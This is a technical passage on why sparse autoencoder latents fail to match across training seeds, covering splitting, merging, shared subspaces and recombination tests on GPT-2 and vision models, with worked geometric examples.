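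Removing unstable latents also did little damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. It did much less damage than removing stable latents, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely they fire. An unmatched latent is therefore less likely to be important to the model than a matched one, at least in this setting.

Even if a latent has no match in another SAE, that SAE might still represent the same concept with several latents or with a different set of directions.

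### One latent in one run, several in another

Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents illustrate the simplest case. Suppose that one SAE has a single base64 latent and another has three, which divide its tokens equally between them and fire just as strongly. If each of the three has a decoder cosine of 0.9 with the single latent, its code cosine is $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$, and its layer error is

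$$1 + \tfrac{1}{3} - 2 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.73.$$

All three together have an error of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, so the group would pass even though no single latent would. One-to-one pairing by decoder direction would match one of the three to the base64 latent and leave the other two without a proper counterpart.

SAEs can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of inputs with three colours and three shapes. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two per input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one per input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and contribute equally, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A latent that merges $k$ such concepts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$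 with each, so a latent that merges three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would not match any of them at the usual threshold.

Leask and colleagues looked for such mixtures in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A run with an Einstein latent and a run with only those parts would both represent Einstein, but the Einstein latent might have no match in the other run.

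Splitting can also reverse as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tracked the prefix "a" through SAEs of different sizes on a text embedding model. With 512 latents, one latent detected at least 88% of the examples for each of the two-letter prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, separate latents detected "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent detected only 24% to 39% of those examples. In much larger SAEs, a latent for the whole prefix returned. This temporary loss did not occur when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

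Splitting is a doubtful explanation for most of the disagreement between seeds. If it were the main cause, increasing the number of active latents should increase the overlap, but Paulo and Belrose found that it reduces it. They make a similar argument against absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Absorption becomes more common with fewer active latents and with longer training, yet the overlap between seeds rises in both cases. They found no absorption in their SAEs, although the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and their SAEs were trained on the output of an MLP.

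Vision SAEs may be more prone to splitting because they process each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes latents that miss patches inside the objects they should cover, with neighbouring patches of the same object activating different latents. It argues that when the number of active latents is fixed, latents for pieces of a concept can give a better reconstruction than a latent for the whole concept.

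### Different directions in the same subspace

A concept may also need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that trace out curved shapes in activation space. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that always fire together and span the space containing it, or it can tile the shape, with each latent covering its own section. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mix the two. They argue that different seeds can lead to different but equally valid dictionaries because many sets of directions work equally well.

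For example, SAE A could have four latents in a plane, with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, while SAE B has the same directions rotated by 45°. If each encoder direction equals its decoder direction and all biases are zero, both SAEs reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, with at most two active latents. Yet the highest cosine between a latent of A and a latent of B is about 0.71, barely enough for a match. In four dimensions, the highest cosine between the latents of a similar pair of SAEs, with eight latents each, can be as low as 0.5.

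Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something like this happens on GPT-2. They collected the decoder directions of the unstable latents of run $s$ in a matrix $X_s$. From another run $a$, they took the $r$-dimensional subspace that best fits its own unstable directions, and measured how much of $X_s$ lies inside it:

$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}$$

Here $P_a$ projects onto the subspace from run $a$. The result is 1 if the subspace contains all the unstable directions of run $s$. In the plane example, the result would be 1 for $r = 2$, even though the individual directions differ. On GPT-2, the subspace from one run fitted the unstable directions of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own best subspaces did.

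That finding is less specific than it may seem, because the unstable directions fill a large part of the space. Their effective rank corresponds to about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any set of directions. Better evidence that the region is distinctive comes from a simple linear classifier, which could identify unstable latents from their decoder directions and worked almost as well on runs it hadn't been trained on. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

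### A test with a known plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the generic directions almost perfectly, and the latents for those directions nearly always reappeared across seeds. The latents for the directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were more alike across seeds than random subspaces.

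The experiment shows that features in a small shared subspace can be hard to recover individually, but rotation within the plane can't fully explain this. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent matches anything within about 46° on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If each run had 20 latents pointing in random directions within the plane, a latent would find a match in another run 99.7% of the time. A match rate of 25% suggests that many learned latents point partly out of the plane.

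Choosing different directions prevents matches only if there are too few latents to cover the region. Four evenly spaced latents guarantee a match at 0.7 anywhere in a plane, but the same guarantee takes at least 120 in ten dimensions and about 5,000 in 20. This explanation is therefore more plausible for the broad region that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 than for a small structure such as the loop of weekdays.

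The data still contained the true directions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. The method required knowing how many directions to look for. Putting the recovered directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder didn't improve the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

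### Why several latents rarely replace a missing one

If the other SAE contains the missing concept in pieces, one might expect to recover the original latent by combining the pieces. Li tried this in two ways. A greedy search added up to eight latents from the second SAE, one at a time, as long as each brought the total closer to the original latent's contribution. A regression found the best weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. The table shows the results for pairs in which at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower:

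| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly matched pairs | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Pass with the single match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with the greedy search | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass with the weighted sum | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Greedy search found nothing to add | 1,953 | 1,088 | 466 |

The weighted sums turned only 17 of 3,814 poorly matched pairs into good matches. They helped more with near misses. Among pairs with both cosines above 0.7, they raised the number that passed from 304 to 343, from 1,057 to 1,100, and from 1,790 to 1,841.

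For 86% to 95% of the poorly matched pairs, the greedy search found nothing to add, which is strong evidence against clean splitting as the usual reason for poor matches in these SAEs. If a latent splits cleanly, each piece fires only on the original latent's tokens and just as strongly. Adding such a piece reduces the error whenever its decoder cosine with the original is above 0.5, so the search would have found it.

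A missing match is weaker evidence against a shared subspace, because two sets of latents can span the same space even if no fixed combination of latents from one set reproduces the contribution of a latent from the other on every input. The two SAEs in the plane are an example. We can compare the contributions of A's latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and the two latents of B nearest to it on eight inputs. None of these latents fires on the three inputs not listed.

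| Input | A's latent (1, 0) | B's latent (0.71, 0.71) | B's latent (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) |

B's two latents add up to exactly what A's latent contributes only on the input $(1, 0)$. Over all eight inputs, using both of B's latents gives a layer error of 1, no better than removing nothing. The best weighted sum of all four of B's latents gives each of these two a weight of 0.5 and still has an error of 0.5, twice Li's bound. The greedy search would also find nothing to add.

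Merged concepts cause the same problem. If A has a latent for "blue" and B has latents only for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", each of B's latents also encodes a shape. The best weighted sum of B's latents again has an error of 0.5, even though B represents blue whenever it occurs.

Li's results and those of Gerasimov and colleagues are compatible because two runs can cover the same region of activation space but divide it up so differently that neither can reproduce the other's individual latents. The causes of poor matches may also differ between the studies, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Li trained ReLU SAEs on vision models.

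A group ablation, which removes all the poorly matched latents from a run at once, could help decide between these possibilities if done on both runs and compared by the change in the model's output. In the plane example, removing all four latents subtracts the same vector from every input in both SAEs, although no latent in one can replace a latent in the other. If the two group ablations on a real model had very different effects, the missing matches would reflect a real difference in what the two SAEs capture.
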